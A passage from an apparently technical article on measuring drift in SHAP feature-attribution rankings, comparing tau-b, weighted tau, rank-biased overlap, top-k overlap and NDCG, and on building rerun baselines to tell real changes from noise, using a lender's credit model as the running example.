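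In their experiments, several gradient-based methods, which tend to be noisy, did well on the randomisation test when it was scored with an image-similarity measure that has the same weakness. But Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation were better at finding the parts of an image that affected the network's output when blurred. A lender that chose the explanation method whose tau fell furthest after retraining could likewise select the noisiest one.

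Binder and colleagues recommend using such a similarity score only to check whether randomisation has had any effect, not to rank the methods that pass this check. They also suggest comparing only the features the model responds to.

### Four remedies for a model with 100 features

The lender can reduce the effect of near-zero features by excluding them, treating them as tied, grouping them or keeping a fixed list of features. The table uses the earlier model, with ten important features and 90 near-zero ones in random order, and assumes that the lender can separate the two sets perfectly. It gives tau-b when the important features stay the same, when they reverse their order, and when one of the other 90 becomes the most important feature.

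| Method | Top ten unchanged | Top ten reversed | New feature in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all 100 features | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Keep features above their error at either date | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.64 |
| Treat features below their error as tied at zero | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Combine the 90 features into one group | 1.00 | −0.64 | 0.64 |
| Use a fixed list of January's top ten | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

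Keeping the features whose importance exceeds its estimation error at either date gives the clearest results. Requiring this at both dates would discard the new leading feature, which is the change the lender most needs to see. The main drawback of filtering is that it discards any information in the small features, including importance they hold as a group. Estimating each feature's error also takes extra work, such as repeated runs.

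Zero is a poor cut-off because tree models sometimes use noise features and SHAP can give these features non-zero values, as *LLpowershap* (2024) points out. *LLpowershap* therefore adds five random features with different distributions and uses the highest-scoring one in each round of training as a benchmark. This requires retraining the model. Claborne and colleagues also found that adding noise features can disturb the ranking of the real ones, although they added at least 100.

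Even a good cut-off lets some noise through. If noise exceeds it 5 percent of the time, about four of the 90 features will pass in January and a different four in June. The January four all rank above the June four in January and below them in June, which creates 16 discordant pairs. Including these eight features lowers the expected tau from 1 to 0.71, although the order of the top ten has not changed.

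Treating small features as tied keeps all 100 features in the comparison, but it has the same drawback as leaving in unused features. Pairs of a small feature and an important one keep tau-b at 0.90 even when the order of the top ten reverses. Tau-a is not a good alternative, because it would be only 0.19 even if nothing important had changed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* instead tests whether the two features in each pair differ reliably in importance across at least five retrained models, and treats them as tied if they do not. This also works for important features that are hard to tell apart. But feature A may tie with B, and B with C, while A clearly ranks above C. No single list of ranks can represent all three relationships, so the lender would have to count the pairs directly.

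Grouping keeps the small features' combined importance but loses any change within the group. The table is based on the assumption that the group ranks last in January and rises to first when one of its features becomes dominant. If the 90 small features together already ranked first, tau would stay at 1 despite the change. Several groups based on meaning, such as payment history or spending by type of merchant, would keep more detail than one group for everything else.

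Correlation alone is a poor basis for grouping features. In the breast-cancer data, 69 percent of feature pairs are in the same correlated group. If the order within every group were random, the expected tau would be about 0.31. The observed 36.6 discordant pairs correspond to a tau of about 0.83 if the ranking covers all 30 features. Many correlated features therefore kept a stable order, which grouping would have discarded.

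A fixed list is the easiest method to repeat. *MCIR* (2026) uses one to study the effect of adding up to 32 near-copies of a feature to a model's data. It calculates tau-b only on the original features, so the copies don't add pairs to the score. But a fixed list leaves out features that become important later. If a feature outside the lender's January top ten becomes the most important in June, tau is still 1. The lender should also report the share of importance outside the list at each date.

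None of the methods that remove small features corrects the problem with cosine similarity. In the fraud model, excluding the merchants raises the cosine from 0.98 to 1. The share of importance outside a list of the ten main features doesn't show the change either, because it is 0.5 in both January and June. To detect the change, the lender needs to group the merchants in a meaningful way or calculate how much importance has moved across all features.

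### Jumps at the cut-off

A cut-off can make tau-b jump after a tiny change in one feature. Suppose the lender treats every attribution below 0.0100 as tied at zero. Ten features are well above that level, and an eleventh rises from 0.0099 in January to 0.0101 in June. It is no longer tied with the 89 features still at zero, so tau-b falls from 1 to 0.96. If five features crossed the cut-off, tau-b would fall to 0.83.

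Excluding features below a cut-off can also make tau jump, sometimes upwards. If 9 of the 45 pairs among the top ten are discordant, tau is 0.60. When an eleventh feature just passes the cut-off and ranks last at both dates, it adds ten concordant pairs and raises tau to 0.67, even though the ranking of the other ten is no more stable.

Hwang and colleagues observe that a top-three list can change because features near the cutoff swap places, even when the leading feature stays the same. More precise estimates can reduce such changes. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests StableSHAP, a method that samples some features more than others to find which rank highest. With the same total number of samples, StableSHAP made fewer errors in the top ranks than a method that sampled every feature equally.

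More precise estimates cannot remove the jumps entirely, because a feature's true importance may lie close to the cut-off. Using a fixed list of features avoids the jumps until the lender revises the list. Without a fixed list, the lender can place the cut-off in a wide gap between attributions, then recalculate the score with slightly higher and lower cut-offs. If the score changes substantially, the lender should report the range of scores.

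Some models have no clear gap between important and near-zero features. In Ozechi's detector, 362 to 367 of the 376 features had non-zero importance, so removing exact zeros would leave almost all of them. For the unchanged detector, importance was about as spread out as if 206 to 222 features had shared it equally. Any cut-off would therefore be partly arbitrary, and using only one would make the result look more certain than it is.

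## Measures that give more weight to the top features

A measure can keep every feature, rather than dropping those below a cut-off, and give more weight to changes near the top of the ranking. Tau gives every pair of features the same weight. In a ranking of ten features, swapping the top two makes one of the 45 pairs discordant and gives a tau of 0.96, and so does swapping the bottom two. A lender would want to know about the swap at the top, because it changes the main reason for many refusals, but could safely ignore the one at the bottom.

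### Weighted tau

Vigna gives each pair of features a weight that depends on their ranks. If the two features rank *r* and *s*, counting from 1 at the top, the pair's weight is 1/*r* + 1/*s*. Weighted tau is then calculated like ordinary tau, with weights in place of counts:

$$\tau_w=\frac{\text{weight of concordant pairs}-\text{weight of discordant pairs}}{\text{weight of all pairs}}$$

For ten features, the weights of the 45 pairs add up to 26.4. Swapping the top two features, whose pair has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, gives a weighted tau of 1 − 3/26.4 = 0.89. Swapping the features at ranks 9 and 10, whose pair has a weight of only 0.21, gives 0.98. Because the ranks differ between January and June, Vigna calculates the score once with each date's ranks and averages the two. Ties change the denominator in the same way as for tau-b.

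Vigna adds the two features' weights because multiplying them would give very little weight to a swap between the first and last features. Among ten features, that pair would have a weight of 1 × 1/10 = 0.1, a fifth of the top pair's weight. With addition, its weight is 1.1, nearly three quarters of the top pair's.

The weights could also shrink faster or more slowly than 1/*r*. Vigna compared the options on the four million pages of English Wikipedia, ranked in several ways, including by the number of links to each page and by PageRank, which gives more credit for links from important pages. These two rankings share 18 of their top 20 pages, but ordinary tau between them is only 0.75 because the order of obscure pages is mostly noise. With 1/*r* weights, tau rises to 0.95. Weights that shrink logarithmically give 0.76, close to ordinary tau. Weights that shrink with the square of the rank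 give 1.00 and no longer distinguish any of the sensible rankings from one another.

Weighted tau also revealed a bad ranking that tau did not. A measure called closeness gives high scores to nearly isolated pages, so its top 20 includes a remix album and several lists of members of parliament. Tau between closeness and a corrected version is 0.92 because the two agree on most ordinary pages, but weighted tau is 0.28.

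This evidence supports weights of 1/*r* for very long rankings, but Vigna concedes that such a measure is hard to assess systematically. In a model with ten stable features and 90 in random order, the expected weighted tau is 0.61, compared with 0.19 for tau. With 990 features in random order, the expected weighted tau is 0.40. Weighting therefore reduces the effect of near-zero features without removing it, and it makes real changes at the top easier to see. In the 100-feature model, reversing the order of the ten stable features lowers weighted tau by 0.10 and tau by 0.02.

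Like tau, weighted tau ignores the sizes of the attributions. It is also easy to miscalculate. SciPy's function for weighted tau treats the largest values as the most important, so if an analyst passes in ranks, with 1 for the top feature, the function gives the most weight to the least important features. This mistake would swap the scores of 0.89 and 0.98 in the ten-feature example.

### Top-k overlap

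*Top-k overlap*, which Shivogo reported for the top ten, compares only the sets of the *k* most important features. If the two sets share *z* features, the overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is

$$J=\frac{z}{2k-z}$$

Some papers divide by *k* instead, so two top tens with nine features in common can score 0.82 or 0.90.

The score is easy to explain to someone who uses the model, but it doesn't measure order within the top *k*. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that two top-ten lists would count as very close even if one were the reverse of the other. The score also depends on *k*. For the lender's January and June vectors, the overlap is 1 for the top two and top three features, 0.60 for the top four because region has replaced tenure, and 1 again for all five.

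The overlap expected by chance depends on how many features the model has. Two random sets of ten out of 100 features share one feature on average. But if Shivogo's credit models had 14 features, as the reported taus suggest, any two top tens would share at least six, and random top tens would have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Shivogo's lowest overlap, 0.82, is higher than that, but about 4 percent of random pairs would reach it. Comparing only the top four or five features would have been a harder test.

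Neither overlap nor a rank correlation shows whether the attributions have changed in size. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studied what happens to individual explanations when a model receives numbers such as age as ranges. The three most important features stayed the same, and the median Spearman correlation never fell below 0.979, but the sizes of the SHAP values changed by up to 59 times the method's sampling noise. This change was real and the rankings did not reflect it, though it may have been small in practical terms, since the noise may have been tiny.

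### Rank-biased overlap

*Rank-biased overlap*, or RBO, avoids choosing a single *k* by averaging the overlap at every depth. Let *A<sub>d</sub>* be the number of features that the two top-*d* lists share, divided by *d*. Then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The persistence parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. One way to choose *p* is to imagine a person reading down the list who continues from each feature to the next with probability *p*. This person reads 1/(1 − *p*) features on average, which is ten for *p* = 0.9 and four for *p* = 0.75. A lender that gives refused applicants up to four reasons might therefore choose 0.75.

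RBO also works on lists that are incomplete or have different members, which is why people who compare search engines often use it. With *p* = 0.9, the first ten ranks carry 86 percent of the weight, so someone who has saved only the top ten features from each ranking can still estimate the score and calculate how much the missing ranks could change it.

The table compares four measures on a ranking of ten features. The last row gives the average over random rankings.

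| Change | Tau | Weighted tau | Top-5 overlap | RBO, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 swap | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ranks 5 and 6 swap | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Ranks 9 and 10 swap | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| The whole order reverses | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated rankings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

RBO's high scores in the last two rows come from comparing complete lists of the same features. At *d* = 10, the lists overlap fully whatever their order. For *n* features, the chance level is (1 − *p<sup>n</sup>*)/(*n*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.65 here but 0.10 for 100 features. An RBO of 0.65 could therefore mean no relationship in a model with 10 features and a strong one in a model with 100. Vigna notes that RBO is not a correlation, since reversing a list does not produce a fixed minimum.

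Ties need a decision here too. Corsi and Urbano define three versions of RBO that differ in what a tie means:

- RBO<sup>w</sup> assumes that tied features really share a rank, so they all enter the list together.
- RBO<sup>a</sup>, like tau-a, averages over all the orders the tied features might have.
- RBO<sup>b</sup>, like tau-b, corrects for the information lost through ties.

For two identical vectors with three important features and seven zeros, RBO<sup>a</sup> is 0.92 with *p* = 0.9, while RBO<sup>w</sup> and RBO<sup>b</sup> are both 1. When the zeros belong to features that neither model uses, RBO<sup>w</sup> has the most suitable interpretation, because those features really are equally important. When rounding or estimation error has hidden the features' true order, RBO<sup>b</sup> is the better choice for comparing two dates.

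### Kendall distance for lists with different members

Sometimes only the top-*k* lists survive, for example in old monitoring reports. Ordinary tau requires the same features in both lists. Fagin and colleagues extend it by taking every pair of features that appear in either list and adding up penalties:

| Where the two features appear | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both features are in both lists | 1 if their order differs, otherwise 0 |
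| Both are in one list, and only one of them is in the other | 1 if the missing feature ranked higher in the list that has both, otherwise 0 |
| Each is in a different list | 1 |
| Both are in one list, and neither is in the other | *p* |

A listed feature must outrank an unlisted one, so the order of a pair is unknown only when one list contains both features and the other contains neither. Setting the penalty *p* for such pairs to 0 treats them as if the lists agreed, and setting it to 1/2 is neutral. This *p* is unrelated to RBO's persistence parameter.

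In the earlier example, the model's dominant feature stayed in place while every secondary feature changed. Its top three were features 1, 2 and 3 in January and features 1, 4 and 5 in June. Feature 1 ranks above all the others in both lists, so its four pairs add nothing. The four pairs that combine feature 2 or 3 with feature 4 or 5 add 1 each. The pairs (2, 3) and (4, 5) add *p* each. The distance is therefore 4 + 2*p*, which is 4 if *p* is 0 and 5 if *p* is 1/2. For two lists of three with no features in common, the distances would be 9 and 12.

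The value of *p* can come from a software default, as with the function in R Documentation's *Calculate modified Kendall's tau distance*, which uses 0; the documentation warns of a potential problem with other values. Fagin and colleagues prove that many distances between top-*k* lists, including this one with different values of *p*, stay within constant multiples of each other, whatever *k* is. This is useful for designing algorithms, but changing *p* or switching distances could still move a result across a lender's fixed alert threshold.

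Kendall's tau treats a swap of ranks 1 and 2 the same as a swap of ranks 9 and 10. *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, by Kumar and Vassilvitskii, addresses this by adding weights for a feature's position and relevance, but the analyst must choose both sets of weights.

### Top-100 lists for a malware detector

A larger problem arises when the lists share few features. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) present a dataset of about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 for studying how malware changes. They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. For each month, they computed SHAP values for 100 apps and compared the 100 most important features with the previous month's, using Jaccard and Kendall distances.

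The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, stayed close to 0.9, so neighbouring months shared only about 18 of their 100 leading features (18/182 ≈ 0.1). Random lists would share about two, so the detector's explanations had some continuity, but most of the leading features changed every month. Some of this change may come from estimating thousands of attributions with only 100 apps. Haque and colleagues repeated each monthly run five times but do not report how much each month's five lists differed.

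They describe the Kendall distance as moderate but steady and conclude that the order of the important features fluctuated too. The meaning of this distance depends on how the calculation treated the 164 features that appear in only one of the two lists. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives a formula. The guide to the code, IQSeC Lab's *LAMDA*, explains that one script saves the index numbers of the top features in a text file and another draws the graphs, but it doesn't explain how those 164 features were treated either.

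The choice of calculation would make a large difference. The table shows the distance that four possible calculations would give for two lists with 18 features in common, if the order of those features in one list were unrelated to their order in the other.

| Calculation | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Share of discordant pairs among the 18 common features | 0.50 |
| Fagin's distance with *p* = 0, divided by its maximum | 0.83 |
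| Fagin's distance with *p* = 1/2, divided by its maximum | 0.78 |
| Share of discordant pairs when the lists of index numbers go directly into a tau function | About 0.50 |

The 18 common features form 153 pairs, less than 1 percent of the 16,471 pairs among all the features in the two lists, so a calculation on those pairs alone leaves out nearly all the others. Fagin's distance covers all the pairs, but 6,724 of them get the full penalty because one feature is only in the first list and the other is only in the second. With *p* = 0, the distance could therefore only range from 0.67 to 0.98, and it would largely duplicate the Jaccard distance.

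The last calculation in the table results from confusing a ranked list with a list of ranks. It would give a moderate, steady value every month, since the index numbers are unrelated to importance. The calculation on common features would also give such a value, and it is unclear from the published material which calculation Haque and colleagues used. They are also inconsistent about direction, writing first that low distances mean consistent explanations and then that low Kendall values indicate drift. Only the Jaccard result can support a conclusion about the detector.

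Order is easier to compare when the lists share most of their features. For API Graph, an older dataset, Haque and colleagues found that both distances between top-1,000 lists were mostly below 0.3. A Jaccard distance below 0.3 means the lists shared at least 824 of their 1,000 features. A study that reports a Kendall distance for top-*k* lists should also give the formula and the number of features the lists share.

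### The alert score in Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor

Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor instead compares training attributions with live ones using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure also used to judge search results. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* that they wanted a score that responds to changes in the ranking, but responds more when an important feature falls than when a minor one falls by the same number of places.

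To calculate NDCG, the service puts the features in their live order, divides each feature's training attribution by log<sub>2</sub>(*i* + 1), where *i* is the feature's live rank, and adds up the results. It then does the same with the features in their training order, which gives the highest possible total. NDCG is the first total divided by the second.

AWS illustrates the score with a college-admissions model:

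| Feature | Training | Live |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

$$\mathrm{NDCG}=\frac{0.05/1+0.50/1.58+0.70/2}{0.70/1+0.50/1.58+0.05/2}=\frac{0.715}{1.040}\approx0.69$$

The ranking has completely reversed, so tau is −1, and cosine similarity is 0.32. An NDCG of 0.69 looks much milder, although it is still below 0.90, the threshold at which the service raises an alert. NDCG is lowest when the order reverses, so its minimum for these training attributions is 0.69, not 0. The minimum varies from model to model. It is 0.65 for the lender's January vector, and it would be 1 for a model whose features all had equal attributions, so no alert could ever occur for that model.

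For the lender's January and June vectors, NDCG is 0.95, which would not trigger an alert. Swapping income and debt lowers the score by 0.05, while swapping region and tenure lowers it by only 0.003. NDCG depends on the order of the live attributions but not their sizes, so it is exactly 1 if income rises from 40 to 75 percent of the total importance and the order stays the same. If a feature that was unimportant in training becomes dominant, only its change in rank affects the score.

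These properties make NDCG a reasonable way to detect large changes among the features that mattered in training, and noise among features with small attributions hardly affects it. The 0.90 threshold has less support. Nigenda and colleagues tested how reliably the service's bias alerts work with different sample sizes, but they report no similar test for attributions. A lender could choose its own threshold by calculating the lowest NDCG possible for its training vector and the scores for a few changes it would want to catch.

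The service's closure to new customers in July 2026 does not affect existing customers. AWS says it will maintain the service but does not plan to add features. Anyone with two attribution vectors can calculate NDCG without the service in a few lines of code.

### When the measure changes the ranking of methods

The choice of measure also affects research that compares methods by their stability or accuracy scores. One example is research on class imbalance, where one outcome is rare, such as loan default. Analysts may correct the imbalance by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or creating artificial cases, and each correction can change the model's explanations.

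In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity* (2026), Kara simulated six class imbalance treatments and scored them with 11 measures. A supplement uses tau to show how closely the measures agreed on the ranking of the treatments. Six treatments form 15 pairs, so each tau corresponds to a number of pairs that two measures put in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
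|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau and RBO | 0.87 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau and cosine similarity | 0.60 | 3 |
| Top-5 overlap and top-7 overlap | 0.60 | 3 |
| Kendall's tau and total absolute error | 0.20 | 6 |
| Cosine similarity and total absolute error | −0.20 | 9 |

Measures based on rank mostly agreed with each other. Cosine similarity ranked the treatments in the same order as a measure that counts how many of the top five features the explanation recovered, which is consistent with its emphasis on large entries. It ordered most pairs of treatments differently from the sum of the absolute errors in all the attributions. Changing *k*, the number of top features counted, from 5 to 7 altered the ranking of the treatments as much as switching from tau to cosine similarity, so a study that reports only one value of *k* may give an arbitrary result.

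The supplement does not report which treatment ranked first under each measure. Tau can be −0.20 even if both measures rank the same treatment first, so these figures show that the order changed but not that the top treatment did. They also come from six treatments, where swapping two adjacent ones changes tau by 0.13.

One favourable score is weak evidence that a treatment is harmless. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE, which creates artificial cases of the rare outcome, barely changed the ranking of 48 features in a credit model (Spearman correlation 0.96). The importance values of the top features also stayed roughly the same, which makes the finding more convincing than the correlation alone. But the finding covers only one dataset and one treatment.

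### Scores to report together

When the lender has two complete vectors, it needs only a few scores, provided that they respond to different kinds of change. It can leave out RBO and Fagin's distance, which are mainly useful when only two top-*k* lists remain. NDCG is useful as an alarm but adds little when both vectors are available.

| Score | January to June | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
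| Tau-b | 0.60 | It counts every change of order equally |
| Weighted tau | 0.57 | A value well below tau-b suggests swaps near the top, and one well above it suggests swaps near the bottom |
| Overlap of the top four | 0.60 | It shows whether new features have joined those that matter most |
| Cosine similarity | 0.96 | It responds when the leading features change in size, even if their order stays the same |
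| Share of importance that moved | 0.15 | It counts small features by their actual size, so many small changes add up |

The lender should fix *k* before seeing the June results, since the overlap here would have been 1 for the top three. Four is a sensible choice because a refused applicant can expect four reasons. Weighted tau is close to tau-b here because one swap was at the top of the ranking and the other at the bottom. The overlap is the only one of the five scores that points directly to region, which replaced tenure in the top four.

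## Deciding whether a drop is larger than noise

The lender still cannot tell whether any of these five scores is unusually low. If it had calculated January's vector twice, with new random seeds or a retrained model, the two versions would also have differed. The lender has reason to act on June's vector only if it differs from January's by more than the two January versions would differ from each other.

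### The p-value that comes with tau

SciPy's tau function returns a p-value with the score, and an analyst may be tempted to use it as the test. This p-value is the probability that two unrelated rankings would get a tau at least as far from zero. For unrelated rankings of *n* features without ties, tau averages zero and has a variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau)=\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

The standard deviation is 0.25 for 10 features and 0.07 for 100. With 100 features, a tau of 0.14 is therefore significant at the 5 percent level. If the lender's tau fell from 0.95 to 0.30, the p-value would still be far below 0.001, because rankings with a tau of 0.30 are clearly related. With five features, June's tau of 0.60 has a p-value of 0.23, and a single swap between neighbours gives 0.08. A low p-value only rules out the already implausible hypothesis that June's ranking is unrelated to January's,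 and five features can be too few to do even that.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) has the same difficulty with a related test. The study trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed, and ranked 79 features by global importance in each model. It used Kendall's W to measure agreement across all 100 rankings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

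| Features ranked | Kendall's W | Chi-square statistic | Value needed at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 79 | 0.98 | 7,627 | 99.6 |
| The top five | 0.93 | 372 | 9.5 |
| Six of middling importance | 0.34 | 168 | 11.1 |

The study takes the first chi-square result as confirmation that the consistency was not due to chance. But the six middling features also pass the test easily, even though their W of 0.34 means the average correlation between two models' rankings is only 0.33. With 100 rankings of six features, any W above 0.02 would pass.

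The W values are more informative. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, while one indicator of repayment status ranked anywhere from 15th to 61st. All the models separated defaulters from non-defaulters about equally well (AUC 0.774 to 0.781). The study chose the six features because their ranks varied most, so 0.34 is close to a worst case, not typical of the middle of the ranking. It still supports the study's advice to test such features before giving them to customers as reasons for a decision.

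### Building a rerun baseline

A *rerun baseline* is the spread of scores between repeated runs when nothing real has changed. The lender can build one in four steps:

1. Keep January's model and repeat the explanation with new seeds, so that the software draws new background rows and new subsets of features.
2. Retrain the model several times on resampled January data, drawing cases with replacement until each sample is as large as the original, and explain every new model.
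3. Within each group, score every pair of runs, preparing the vectors exactly as for the January–June comparison. Twenty runs give 190 pairs.
4. Sort the scores and set the alert at a low percentile, such as the fifth.

The reruns from the first step suit a lender that kept the same model, and the reruns from the second step suit a lender that retrained it. If June's vector comes from different applicants, the reruns should also use different samples of January's applicants.

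Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, compared reruns in this way for models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface. They trained six types of model 20 times each and compared the importance rankings of 47 features across all 190 pairs of runs for each type. For logistic regression, the average Spearman correlation was 0.917, and half of the pairs fell between 0.903 and 0.934. For gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, half of the pairs fell between 0.727 and 0.801. A correlation of 0.85 between January and June would therefore deserve an alert for logistic regression, but for gradient boosting it would be higher than the correlation between most pairs of reruns.

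Each score also needs its own baseline. Gradient boosting had less stable full rankings than logistic regression, but its top five features were the most stable of any model's, with an average overlap of 0.80. One of the small neural networks had an overlap of only 0.38. Balfaqih and Arief attribute the tree models' low full-ranking correlations to the many near-zero features, whose order is mostly noise.

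*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports noise in terms of tau. It split each of three datasets into five parts, trained a model on four, and ranked features by explaining the model's predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been held out once. Tau between the resulting rankings was 0.70 to 0.83. Any two models for the same dataset shared three quarters of their training cases, so models trained on separate data would probably have agreed less.

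### What the reruns should vary

If the reruns vary something that stayed the same between January and June, the baseline overstates the noise and can hide a real drop. *The Attribution Impossibility* trained 50 models on the breast-cancer data and called a pair of features unstable if retraining changed its order more than 10 percent of the time. The share of unstable pairs was 37 percent when every model had its own training and test cases, but 23 percent when all the models shared the same cases and only the seed changed. A lender that explains the same applicants at both dates should therefore use those same applicants in every rerun.

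Shared training data has a similar effect. In Shivogo's credit study, the last model was trained on nine years of data, including all eight years used for the previous model. If attributions behaved like averages over the training cases, these two models would differ only about a quarter as much as two models trained on independent resamples of eight years. A real change could then produce scores that look normal beside those from the independent resamples. The lender can reproduce the overlap by training one model on a resample and the other on the same resample plus a smaller new one.

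The pairs are not independent, because each of the 20 runs appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. The lowest 5 percent is only nine or ten pairs, so one unusual run can determine the alert threshold. Before setting the threshold, the lender should check whether the lowest scores all involve the same run. The lender needs more than 20 runs to estimate a percentile lower than the fifth with any confidence.

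Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the lender checks monthly and sets the alert at the fifth percentile, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 percent if the months are independent. Checking five scores each month could raise the monthly false-alarm rate from 5 percent to as much as 25 percent. Setting each alert at the first percentile would limit that rate to 5 percent at most, but the lender would then miss more real changes. A score above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of stability when the baseline is wide.

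### Fixed cut-offs

Many monitoring systems instead use a fixed cut-off, such as SageMaker's 0.90. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, calls explanations suitable for regulatory documentation if Kendall's W is above 0.7 and advises caution below 0.5. The study calculated W from 30 random subsamples of 200 test cases. One network that processes transactions in sequence scored 0.4962. Larger subsamples would have less sampling error, which would probably have raised this score above 0.5 without any change in the network.

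Another network in the study scored a perfect 1.000, but its ranking covered 64 internal dimensions, while the first ranking covered 431 raw features. Although the study acknowledges this difference, it applies the same cut-offs to both, which makes the scores look comparable.

Even a very high score is hard to judge without reruns. *CredWise* found a Spearman correlation of 0.9959 between its 2017 and 2018 rankings. If rankings from random halves of the 2017 applicants had correlated at 0.999, then 0.9959 would indicate a small but real change.

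### The chance that two features change order

The lender can also estimate which features are likely to swap in a rerun. Suppose two features' true importances differ by Δ, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of *s*√2, so the probability that one run puts the features in the wrong order is

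$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. As before, two runs then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Gap between the features | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| One standard error of each feature | 0.36 |
| Two | 0.14 |
| Three | 0.03 |
| Four | 0.005 |

The 27 percent given earlier for near-zero features is for a gap of √2 standard errors, because the gap there was measured against its own standard error.

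In the lender's January vector, age and tenure differ by 0.05, as do tenure and region, and all other gaps are at least 0.10. Whether June's tau of 0.60 is strong evidence of a change depends on the standard error of each share, which tau does not take into account. If the standard error is 0.02, the tau between two reruns would be 0.80 about 14 percent of the time and 0.60 or lower only about 0.3 percent of the time, so June's result would be strong evidence of a change. If the standard error is 0.05, the average tau between reruns would be 0.79, and 0.60 would be an ordinary result.

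*The Attribution Impossibility* checked the formula for *p* on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. For gaps between 0.5 and 1 standard deviation of the difference, the formula predicted that 22.7 percent of models would have the wrong order, and 22.9 percent did. All 228 pairs with gaps above 1.96 standard deviations changed order less than 5 percent of the time. But for the 674 pairs with gaps below half a standard deviation, the formula predicted 40 percent and the actual figure was 18 percent. An alert threshold calculated from the formula could be much too low for a model with many nearly equal features, so the formula is better for explaining which features swap than for replacing the reruns.

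Even when two features differ significantly in average importance, their order can vary between models. The paper's test divides the average gap across *M* models by its standard error, which shrinks as *M* grows. It treats a result of 1.96 or more as a sign that the order is stable, with an error rate of about 2.5 percent. By the formula above, a pair that just reaches 1.96 is in the wrong order in 19 percent of single models if the test used five models, and in 35 percent if it used 25. The test can therefore show that income matters more than debt on average while the next retrained model still has a fair chance of ranking debt above income.

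Averaging several models at each date reduces *s*, but it can take many models to get a stable order for features of nearly equal importance. For the least stable pair in the breast-cancer data, the order changed in 45 percent of comparisons between single models, 45 percent between averages of 10 models and 30 percent between averages of 25. The paper also reports zero for averages of 50, but there were only 50 models, so that figure probably comes from comparing one average with itself.

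### Separate seeds for the model and the explainer

The noise is usually larger for a single applicant than for global importance. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang and colleagues measured it with two seeds, one for training the model and one for choosing the 100 background rows. They varied one seed at a time over five values, which gave ten pairs of explanations for each case. They tested five types of model on two small datasets (988 loan applicants and 392 patients) and two large ones (about 45,000 people each).

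On the small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, but on the large ones new background rows changed them more. A lender with tens of thousands of borrowers may therefore gain more from a larger background sample than from averaging retrained models. The experiment did not fully separate these two effects, because SHAP also samples subsets of features and the second seed did not control that sampling. This mainly affects the loan-applicant dataset, which had 16 features. The other datasets had ten or fewer, so the software could evaluate every subset.

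To judge whether two explanations were far apart, Hwang and colleagues compared them with two models of random variation. For sizes, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total *T* at random among *d* features. Feature *i* gets a share *m<sub>i</sub>* of the total on average. This share is ρ/*r* for each of *r* leading features and (1 − ρ)/(*d* − *r*) for each of the others. A further setting, κ, determines how closely the random vectors cluster around these averages. The expected squared distance between two such vectors is

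$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_i m_i^2\Bigr)$$

For rankings, Hwang and colleagues used the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and multiplies the probability of any other ranking by *q* for each pair of features it reverses. With ten features and *q* = 0.3, a ranking drawn from the model reverses about 3.5 of the 45 pairs on average. The researchers tried a range of settings for each model and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

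The L2 (straight-line) distance between two vectors almost never exceeded its threshold, but differences between the top-three lists often exceeded theirs. For the neural network FT-Transformer with random background rows, 24 to 30 percent of comparisons were above the threshold on three datasets, and 49 percent were on the fourth, Give Me Some Credit.

The contrast results partly from the thresholds. With Hwang and colleagues' settings, the formula gives an L2 threshold of about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit. The average distance between an explanation with 100 background rows and one with all the training data was only 0.006 to 0.010, so L2 could hardly have exceeded the threshold. Replacing one feature is enough to exceed the top-three threshold, so the 49 percent is the share of comparisons in which the two lists differed. Hwang and colleagues describe both thresholds as reference points,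 not significance tests.

The results for the leading feature need no threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different leading features in 43 percent of comparisons, and the five runs did not all agree for 68 percent of borrowers. On the two small datasets, two runs disagreed in only 4 to 6 percent of comparisons. The share of top-three lists that differed on Give Me Some Credit fell from 49 percent with 100 background rows to 19 percent with 1,600.

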